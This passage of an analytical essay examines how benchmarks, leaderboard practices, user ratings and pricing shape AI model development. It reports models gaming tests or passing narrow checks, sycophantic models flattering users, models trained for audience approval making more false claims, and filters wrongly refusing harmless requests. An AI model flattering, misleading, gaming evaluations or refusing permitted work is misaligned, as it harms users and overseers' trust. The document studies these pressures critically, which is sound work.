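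If buyers choose the top scorer, the benchmark affects market shares, and this effect appears in the selection term of the Price equation. But developers also use scores before anything goes on sale. Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions, each slightly better at different things, and customers see only the one it releases. A clear lead on a leaderboard can settle that choice, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

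Developers can also train on tasks that resemble the test. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives a model a real program with a reported fault and runs hidden tests on the repair. Anyone can collect other faulty programs in the same format and use them for reinforcement learning. Jiayi Pan and colleagues built such a collection in 2024, the 2,438-task SWE-Gym, and training on it raised their agents' SWE-bench scores by up to 19 percentage points. Much of that gain probably reflects better coding, because the faults came from real programs. But a model can also learn habits that help only in this format, such as doing just enough to pass the likely tests.

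### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena, a public website that now goes by the name Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its chance of winning a vote between them is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

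In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues studied two million of these contests. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased versions in a single month before it launched Llama 4 in 2025, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of that year. Developers did not have to publish the ratings of versions they dropped. The paper's NeurIPS version also gives the figure of 27, although its summary no longer names Meta.

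Part of the winner's lead in such a test is luck. Every rating has some error because it is based on a limited number of votes, and the highest-rated version tends to be one whose error raised its rating. If the versions are identical and the typical error is σ points, the highest-rated of ten will on average be rated about 1.5σ too high, and the highest-rated of 27 about 2σ too high.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of this effect: a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These figures imply typical spreads of 65 and 27 points, respectively. Arena's *Our response* objects that the spread in this simulation was arbitrary, and estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

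An experiment on the live site supports Arena's position on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can explain the gap. That margin implies a typical error of about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would rate about 20 points too high. This is much less than 100 points, but it is enough to pass several rivals, since four other models ranked within the 17 points between the two copies.

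Arena adds that this luck disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. But a model's use on Vercel's gateway peaks within a month of release, so the rating may be most inflated when most customers are choosing a model.

A lead that comes from a real difference between versions would last. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena considers this kind of testing a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. The benefit depends on whether Arena's voters want the same things as the developers' customers. Arena limited requests to 12,000 characters, which ruled out many long documents, and its users tended to be programmers and people who like puzzles.

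In another experiment, Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training on Arena's conversations. They fine-tuned three versions of a small model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena, and compared each version's answers to 500 difficult Arena requests with those of a similar Llama model. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

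Arena replies that a language model, not people, judged these comparisons, and that the 500 requests are a fixed set rather than the live site. This is a fair objection to the claim that Arena data can improve a model's ranking by 112%, since that figure is only the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. The flat exam scores don't prove that the gains were meaningless, because a model can learn to explain things better without learning new facts. Still, a developer with more Arena data could improve its score there without improving much else, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data.

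The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the version of Llama 4 near the top of the leaderboard was not the one Meta released, so customers who chose Llama 4 for its rank got a different model.

Arena made several changes afterwards. In its reply, it promised to state that every developer may test several versions, and to mark retired models. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would label the winner's rating "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes. By September 2025, the operator, then called LMArena, had a policy that included a public log of changes to its methods. But Arena defended publishing results only for models that the public can use, so it did not accept the paper's first recommendation, to publish the score of every tested version.

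### Faulty tests and familiar problems

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that human reviewers checked. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the set no longer measured coding ability well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that the problem description never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

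These two faults make each other worse. At least 82 of the 500 problems have a faulty test, so a programmer who solved all 500 correctly could score as low as 84%. A model that had seen the original repair, including the function name, would pass the tests that the programmer failed. The benchmark may therefore favour memory over skill among the top-scoring models.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because its own models compete on the test. But Epoch AI also rated the benchmark as flawed in September 2026. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems that Scale AI built, found faulty tests there too. LeoDex's headline was about SWE-bench Pro, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. That gap is probably too large for faulty tests to explain, but they could easily change the order of models a few points apart.

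### How much of a score belongs to the model?

To take a test, a model needs a harness, the software that passes it each task, carries out its actions and controls what it can see. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar small games. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on another that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model has in front of it. A long game produces more text than is useful to keep, so some of it has to be dropped or summarised.

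The same model's two scores on the same day differed by 37 points. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one to compare with other developers' models. The Next Web's headline, "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model", overstates the case a little, because OpenAI may have trained Astra to work well with the harness's features, in which case another model would gain less from them.

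A company that runs Astra in OpenAI's own tools may get something close to the higher score, while one that calls it from its own software may not. Selection on the higher score therefore acts on the whole product, not just the model version. Rivals who distil the model's answers would not get the software, although they could write something similar.

Databricks makes a related choice in its coding test. It runs models in two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and reports each model's results from whichever tool gives the better trade-off between cost and quality.

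### Passing without the trait

Eicher's simulation, which copies models according to their test scores, also shows what happens when those scores diverge from the trait the test is meant to detect. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for how well it does on the test and one for its true value, meaning how much good it does in the world. True value has no effect on copying. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it does well on the test but causes harm, although nothing in the simulation intends to deceive.

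When test scores and true value were unrelated, a quarter of beliefs were deceptive by chance at the start, and about 35% were after selection. When the two matched perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive. The average test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 in every case, while average true value ranged from −0.03 to 0.40, so someone who saw only the test scores could not have told these populations apart.

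Eicher then drew the beliefs from three groups: good ones that test well, harmful ones that test equally well, and neutral ones that test poorly. When the harmful group made up 10% of the starting pool, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Some neutral beliefs also fit the definition of deceptive, so the true starting share was probably above 10%. The result follows from the assumption that good and harmful beliefs get the same scores, because selecting on those scores removes the neutral beliefs and the other two groups increase together.

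New variation greatly raised test scores without improving the models. With strong selection, random changes raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.96. True value was slightly below zero, and lower under strong selection than under weak.

Eicher tried several remedies and compared each with an unchanged test:

| Change to the simulation | Test score | True value | Deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
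| New questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs | No clear change | −0.06 | No reported fall |
| Evaluators who get better at detecting true value | −0.10 | +0.05 (borderline) | −4.4 points |
| Both, plus new variation | No clear change | +0.12 | −8.7 points |

Better evaluators reduced deception but also lowered scores, which Eicher describes as economically destructive. A developer that adopted a stricter test alone would look worse than rivals that kept the old one. The three-part combination avoided the drop in scores, but Eicher didn't test the parts in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary.

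The simulation's mechanism fits SWE-bench Verified, though its numbers are not estimates for real models. When solutions leak into training data, the score can keep rising even as its link to skill weakens.

### Do buyers follow the scores?

If buyers ignored benchmarks, flaws in the benchmarks would matter only through their effect on developers. The clearest evidence against a strong link between benchmark scores and buyers' choices comes from Databricks. Le Fil IA reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led Databricks' coding test with a 96% pass rate while its share of the tokens sent to proprietary models on Databricks' gateway fell from 5.5% to 0.6%. Claude Opus 5.5, whose share rose sharply over the same weeks, passed 89.1% of the tasks, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, according to Le Monde Informatique. Meta's Muse Wonder passed 95%, and the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 each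 passed 93.1%, so Opus 5.5 gained the most share but ranked fifth at best on the test.

The average pass rate of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, weighted by share, fell from 92.1% to 89.2%, although neither model changed. The gateway as a whole did not necessarily move to worse models. Fable lost only about five points of share while Opus 5.5 gained 31, so most of the gain came from other models, including older ones that may have scored below 89%.

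The comparison also calls for caution because Databricks built the test from its own engineers' work, while its customers use models for many things besides coding. It published the index on 16 November 2026, after those customers had made their choices, so the comparison can show whether the test predicts share but not whether buyers follow it. The pass rates also fit a test of 101 tasks. If that is the number, Fable 5.1 passed only seven more tasks than Opus 5.5, and chance could account for much of the difference. Fable also cost several times as much per task as Opus.

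Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index in October and also received the largest share of spending on Vercel's gateway, just over 14%, according to TechRadar. But more teams used Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the same index, just ahead of Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, and much of the spending on Fable 5 through Vercel's gateway soon moved to it. Opus 5 also cost half as much, so it is harder to tell whether buyers were following the ranking. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reports from Ramp's data that Fable's share of business spending had stalled, and concludes that clients are less willing to switch automatically to the most advanced model.

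Rank is also less informative when the leading models are close together. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, reported in 2025 that the gap between the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena had narrowed in a year from 11.9% to 5.4%, and the gap between the top two from 4.9% to 0.7%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the rating scale has no natural zero. If ratings were about 1,300, the leader's expected share of votes against the tenth model would have fallen from about 70% to 60%, and its share against the second would have ended at about 51%, a lead few customers would notice.

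The pattern suggests that a good score gets a model onto a buyer's shortlist, and that the choice among shortlisted models then depends heavily on price, habit and ease of use. If so, a higher score speeds growth a lot for weak models and hardly at all for the strongest. Buyers may increasingly choose this way. Customer-service departments made up 13.3% of the AI spending Ramp could classify in October, up from 0.8% in June, and Ramp expects such work to go to fast, cheap models rather than top performers.

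### A simulated market

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether benchmark scores predict market share when buyers care only about accuracy. The researchers scored seven models on 500 factual questions. Ten simulated users then sent questions to the models, saw whether each answer was right, and became more likely to return to a model that had answered correctly. Six models competed for 500 questions, and the seventh joined for another 500.

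The researchers compared the results with a "fair share" proportional to each model's score. They ran the market once with the best model, Qwen3, arriving late and once with a middling model, DeepSeek V3.2, arriving late.

| Model | Test score | Fair share | Final share, Qwen3 late | Final share, DeepSeek late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 28.9% | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 20.4% | 29.4% | 15.8% |
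| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 13.3% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 13.2% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.2 | 9.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.8 | 8.1% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 14.4 | 6.9% | 6.4% | 4.2% |

The two best models on the test finished first and second in the market, whether Qwen3 was there from the beginning or arrived halfway. Below them, test scores predicted little about market rank. When Qwen3 arrived halfway, Llama 3.3, which had come third on the test, finished sixth in the market, behind GPT-OSS, which had come last on the test. Qwen3, one of the top two, ended with 58% of the questions when it was there from the beginning and 36% when it arrived halfway.

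The experiment is small. Llama's 5.6% and GPT-OSS's 6.4% are 28 and 32 questions out of 500, so their order could easily reverse in another run. The fair share is also an arbitrary standard. If every buyer wanted the most accurate model and knew which it was, Qwen3 would take the whole market without any failure of the benchmark. The effect of arriving early is more convincing because it is large and has an obvious cause, which is that users who had already had good answers from one model had less reason to try another.

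Unlike real users, these users also learned at once whether each answer was right. If shares drift away from accuracy even then, they probably drift further when the buyer can't check.

### Do better scores mean better models?

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this and still argue that the scores have tracked real gains. They would say that every test becomes less useful over time, but researchers replace it with a harder one, and the models that led the old test usually do well on the new one.

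In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the old scores were too high, but models that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI ran a similar test in 2024 with new school arithmetic problems. Some model families scored clearly lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest models scored about the same. Neither study covers models as heavily trained on test-like tasks as those of 2026.

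Artificial Analysis has kept replacing the tests in its index. Version 5, from October 2026, added a coding test and a set of 70 scientific tasks, and removed questions from a knowledge test because they were public or too easy. Now 60% of the index depends on private questions or answers, the first time a majority has (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Opus 5.5, which led the old index in September, also led the new one, with 58 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57.

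The new version made more difference lower down the ranking. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. Open-weight developers may have fitted their models more closely to the old public questions. The new tasks may also be harder in areas where those models are weaker. The index can't separate these explanations, but anyone who had relied on the old gap would have underestimated the gap on the new tasks.

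In Eicher's simulation, new questions alone did not help, and true value rose clearly only when the evaluators also became better at judging it. The new coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, is meant to improve the judging by assessing whether a program's maintainer would accept the model's change. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in March 2026 that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written repairs that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Cognition, which built FrontierCode, also trains its own coding models, so it has a stake in what the test counts as good work.

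Scores on such a test should be harder to inflate through memorization or by satisfying a narrow check. But the test ends when the maintainer accepts or rejects a change, so a model keeps its point even if the maintainer later spends months undoing the change.

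## What do users' ratings and habits reward?

A maintainer can test a program by running it, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise to a sister can judge the answer only by how it reads. Developers collect millions of these judgments and use them to shape the next model.

### From a click to the weights

Users' ratings affect a model most directly through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves. If clicks on the buttons feed one of the signals, training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a thumbs-up.

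Users also influence the choice between finished versions. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives a small group the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. It compares the two groups' clicks, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they use the product. Small differences in how many people come back add up quickly. A product that keeps 99% of its users each week has 59% of them after a year, while one that keeps 98% has 35%.

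Complaints are rarer than ratings but usually come with reasons. Ratings also have a known bias. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that people comparing two answers tend to prefer the one that matches the user's stated views, and sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Users also tend to rate an answer before acting on its advice.

### The update of April 2025

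On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered its users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

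Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while clicks score the flattering answer two points higher. The candid answer wins by 0.4 points if clicks make up 20% of the total reward, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 if they make up 40%, and training then pushes the model toward flattery.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. The company weighed their impressions against the test results and launched the version "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it called wrong a week later.

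By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about a day. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

The update did well on users' clicks, but their complaints helped to end it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. People may like one flattering answer but find a weekend of them insincere. But the complaints probably depended on the change being large and sudden. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and if it had spread the same shift over all five, fewer people might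 have noticed.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less. By OpenAI's measurement, sycophantic answers to prompts designed to elicit them fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Paying customers protested so strongly at losing GPT-4o that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

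Some of these customers probably wanted GPT-4o back for its flattery, but that may not explain the whole reaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some people had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and users had lost the choice between them overnight. OpenAI (2026) says that they wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

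OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. This figure probably understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Some users were attached enough to build their own versions before the shutdown, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

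By market share, GPT-4o's fitness had fallen almost to zero, but a vocal minority of customers had passed one of its traits on to later models that everyone used. OpenAI says that their protest directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more personality and let users adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company also credits user feedback for changes to the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant.

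### Do people prefer flattery?

Whether the flattery came back with the warmth depends on how closely the two are linked. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated them in an experiment.

On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, 11 AI models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. One writer asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", according to The Decoder. On more general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action much more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time.

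These rates count only answers that explicitly took a side. For the general requests, that left a median of 885 out of 3,027 answers per model, so most answers neither clearly approved nor disapproved. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from the same forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots. Afterwards they rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend things.

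In the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship, a drop of about half a point on the scale. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness fell by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

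They still preferred the flattering chatbot. In the live experiment, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the study's preprint that people described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, and customers who don't notice flattery have no reason to leave because of it.

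Warmth had much less effect. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, the researchers gave some replies a friendly, human tone and others a neutral, mechanical one, but this made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A developer could therefore restore GPT-4o's warmth without its flattery, but a thumbs-up doesn't show which of the two the user liked.

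The evidence that users prefer flattery is weaker than the evidence that it harms them. According to the preprint, the live experiment compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants might have preferred a candid chatbot that saw both sides to either of these. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured what people said they would do after one session, whereas ChatGPT's users had several days to tire of the April update.

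Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and that regulators should require audits before release. OpenAI's rollback is a partial counterexample, since it took a few days and no regulator ordered it. But users had noticed the flattery in that case, while participants in the experiments mostly seem not to have noticed it.

### Models that compete for an audience

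Companies also use AI models to write advertisements, campaign statements and social media posts, whose success depends on the audience's approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a developer trains a model to win that approval.

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. For each real product, political candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, then chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of this audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false claims and other harmful content.

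The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference to the audience.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | False claims, before → after | Other harmful content, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | Not measured |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | Not measured |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist rhetoric, 23.0% → 25.0% |
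| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist rhetoric, 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging harm, 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging harm, 1.6% → 1.9% |

The biggest winner, Qwen on social media, also made false claims almost three times as often as before. Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model's post about a bombing gave 80 deaths where the news article had at least 78, and one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone although the product description named no material. Llama won more often on social media while making fewer false claims. The increases in false claims occurred even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

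The paper's summary gives more dramatic figures, but it sometimes combines results from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that gained 6.3 points raised deception by only 5.7%, and the method that raised deception by 14.0% gained 5.9 points. The election figures combine one model's gain with the other model's misbehaviour. Only the social media figures, a 7.5-point gain and 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single model and method.

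The "sales" are also simulated customers' choices between two pitches, not purchases. The 14.0% rise in misleading pitches is about three more per thousand. When El and Zou repeated GPT-4o's check of the untrained model three times, the results varied by more than that. The increases in populist rhetoric and in Qwen's social media disinformation are much too large for such variation to explain.

How well the result holds outside the simulation depends on the audience. El and Zou had real people compare pitches from the original and trained versions of Llama. The participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the same share as the simulated customers. This supports the simulation as a model of what people find persuasive, at least for sales. When El and Zou replaced the simulated audience's biographies with demographic profiles, misleading sales claims still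 rose by an average of 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harm fell slightly.

Neither audience could check a claim or return a product. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the effect. A customer whose silicone case turns out to be hard plastic can return it and stop trusting the seller, but a voter who believes a false claim about a candidate may never find out. The experiment is therefore better evidence about markets where the audience judges once and learns nothing afterwards.

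### Refusals

Users notice a refusal at once, so selection can act on it quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable has the same hacking ability as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April not to release to the general public, so Anthropic gave Fable filters that pass risky requests to an older, weaker model.

The filters caught many harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after the release, the filter sent the question to the weaker model. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* describes anger among developers and other users. Some heavy users reportedly left for a rival, but gateway data can't show how many left because of refusals, since Fable also lost most of its early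 teams because of export controls in June.

A filter can mistakenly block a harmless request or let a dangerous one through. Customers notice mistaken blocks and complain. When a dangerous request gets through, the person who made it is satisfied, and the victims are usually not customers. User approval therefore pushes a developer to reduce mistaken blocks but gives it little reason to catch dangerous requests.

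Dangerous requests are also rare, so most blocks may be mistakes. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest. It would block 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. A better filter could more than halve the number of blocks without missing any more dangerous requests. A developer could get the same reduction by making the old filter less strict, but it would then miss more dangerous requests.

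In November 2026, Anthropic advertised a reduction of about this size. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. That is possible, but confirming it would require comparing the share of dangerous requests that each version catches, which the number of blocks doesn't show.

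Better filters are a plausible explanation, because filters have improved before. In Hyperdimensional's *Heiliger Dankgesang*, the policy writer Dean Ball recalls that Anthropic's 2023 models often refused ordinary requests, sometimes in a scolding tone, and that such refusals are now much less common. He blames the old refusals mainly on weak models and underdeveloped guardrails. If he is right, mistaken refusals would have declined even without much pressure from customers, though that pressure probably sped up the decline.

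There is less evidence that users have made developers weaken real safeguards. When it launched Fable, Anthropic planned to secretly reduce the quality of the model's answers to users who seemed to be asking for help building leading language models. Critics objected to the secrecy and to the effect on academic research. Late the next evening, Anthropic announced that it would instead pass these requests openly to Claude Opus 4.8. The protest ended the secrecy but not the restriction, so in this case pressure from users made Anthropic more open. The restriction also protected Anthropic from competitors, so it was not purely a safety measure.

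OpenAI's plans come closer to loosening a limit because users want it. When it retired GPT-4o, the company promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals" and "overly cautious or preachy responses", which could mean correcting mistakes. But it also said it was working on a version of ChatGPT for adults, with more freedom, and had introduced a system to estimate whether a user is under 18. The adult version would change what the model is allowed to do, and whether that weakens a safeguard depends largely on how well the age estimates work.

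Developers can also reduce the pressure to relax safeguards by giving some customers a less restricted version of a model. Anthropic sells such a version, Mythos 5.2, to organisations that pass its checks. A security firm that needs to test for break-ins can then apply for access rather than move to a rival, so Anthropic has less reason to relax the filters for everyone. This approach depends more on the checks, and Anthropic has already made exceptions to them, since its business customers can use Mythos through a code-scanning product without passing them.

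### Do buyers reward candour?

Evidence that buyers pay for candour is harder to find than evidence that people enjoy flattery. According to Greenbot's *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 doubles down on safety, outperforms GPT-5 in coding*, Anthropic aimed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at cautious buyers such as banks and government contractors, who may value a model that admits its limits. A bank has reason to, since it can lose its own money by acting on a flattering credit assessment. But the article describes a sales strategy and gives no figures on whether it worked.

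Retention data provide some indirect support. *The Cinderella "Glass Slipper" Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025), by an investor at a16z, reports that some early users of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenRouter kept using them, and they seem to have stayed because those models solved their problems. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept no group of users for long. A version of Llama 4 had charmed voters on Arena's leaderboard, but Meta released a different one, so Maverick's poor retention doesn't show that charm fails to keep customers. Aubakirova also counts users as retained if they return at all, even months later, and her data can't show whether they came back for a model's honesty or its skill.

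Developers have reduced sycophancy by their own measures. OpenAI reported at GPT-5's launch that in samples of real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% rarer than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% rarer among paying users. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy in automated tests than Claude Opus 4.1. But in outside tests of 11 models, including GPT-5, Cheng and colleagues found that even the least sycophantic model approved of users' actions far more often than people did.

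Anthropic also ran a harder test, in which each model had to continue a real conversation where an earlier Claude model had already been flattering the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 did so 16.5% of the time, and Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, did so 10% of the time. Anthropic explained that it had trained Haiku to push back more, found in testing that this could sometimes feel excessive to the user, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

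## What does price competition reward?

Buyers can compare developers' published prices in advance, but they learn how candid or flattering a model is only by using it. Prices also differ far more than benchmark scores do. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on brain recordings, lists prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with $0.435 and $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. GPT-5.5 therefore cost about 11 times as much for input and 34 times as much for output.

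The bill also depends on how many tokens a model uses, which price lists don't show. A model with half the price per token costs more to use if it writes three times as many tokens. The price per token is therefore a proxy for the cost of a finished task, and estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper differ partly because some measure the price per token and others the cost per task.

### How fast are prices falling?

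Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached an older model's score. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 cost $0.12 and scored 53%. On the fitted trend, the price of reaching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold per year. For other score thresholds, it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year.

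The top of that range seems to come from the price of matching GPT-4o on the same questions, which fell by a factor of about 60 in seven months. The annual figure is extrapolated from those seven months, and Epoch AI cautions that the fastest price drops were recent and may not last. Its data cover April 2023 to March 2025.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the cost of whole benchmark runs, including the extra tokens that newer models use to reason before they answer. It covers models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on the science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was also about 5-fold, but it rests on 13 observations, and the margin of error is wide enough that the cost may have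 risen. Repairing software takes many more steps than answering an exam question, so the evidence for falling prices is weakest for the longest tasks in the study.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model was best rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many, the best available result costs ten times more.

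*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices to build an index of the kind that statistical agencies use. Individual models' prices fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but the price of equally capable models fell by about 40% a year. The difference comes from new models, which launched at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpassed. Two months in 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, account for half of the decline. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

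The 40% estimate depends on a capability scale that Zhu estimated from benchmarks. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check behaved differently for newer models, as they would if questions had leaked into training data. Other ways of handling these errors give central estimates from 29% to 59%.

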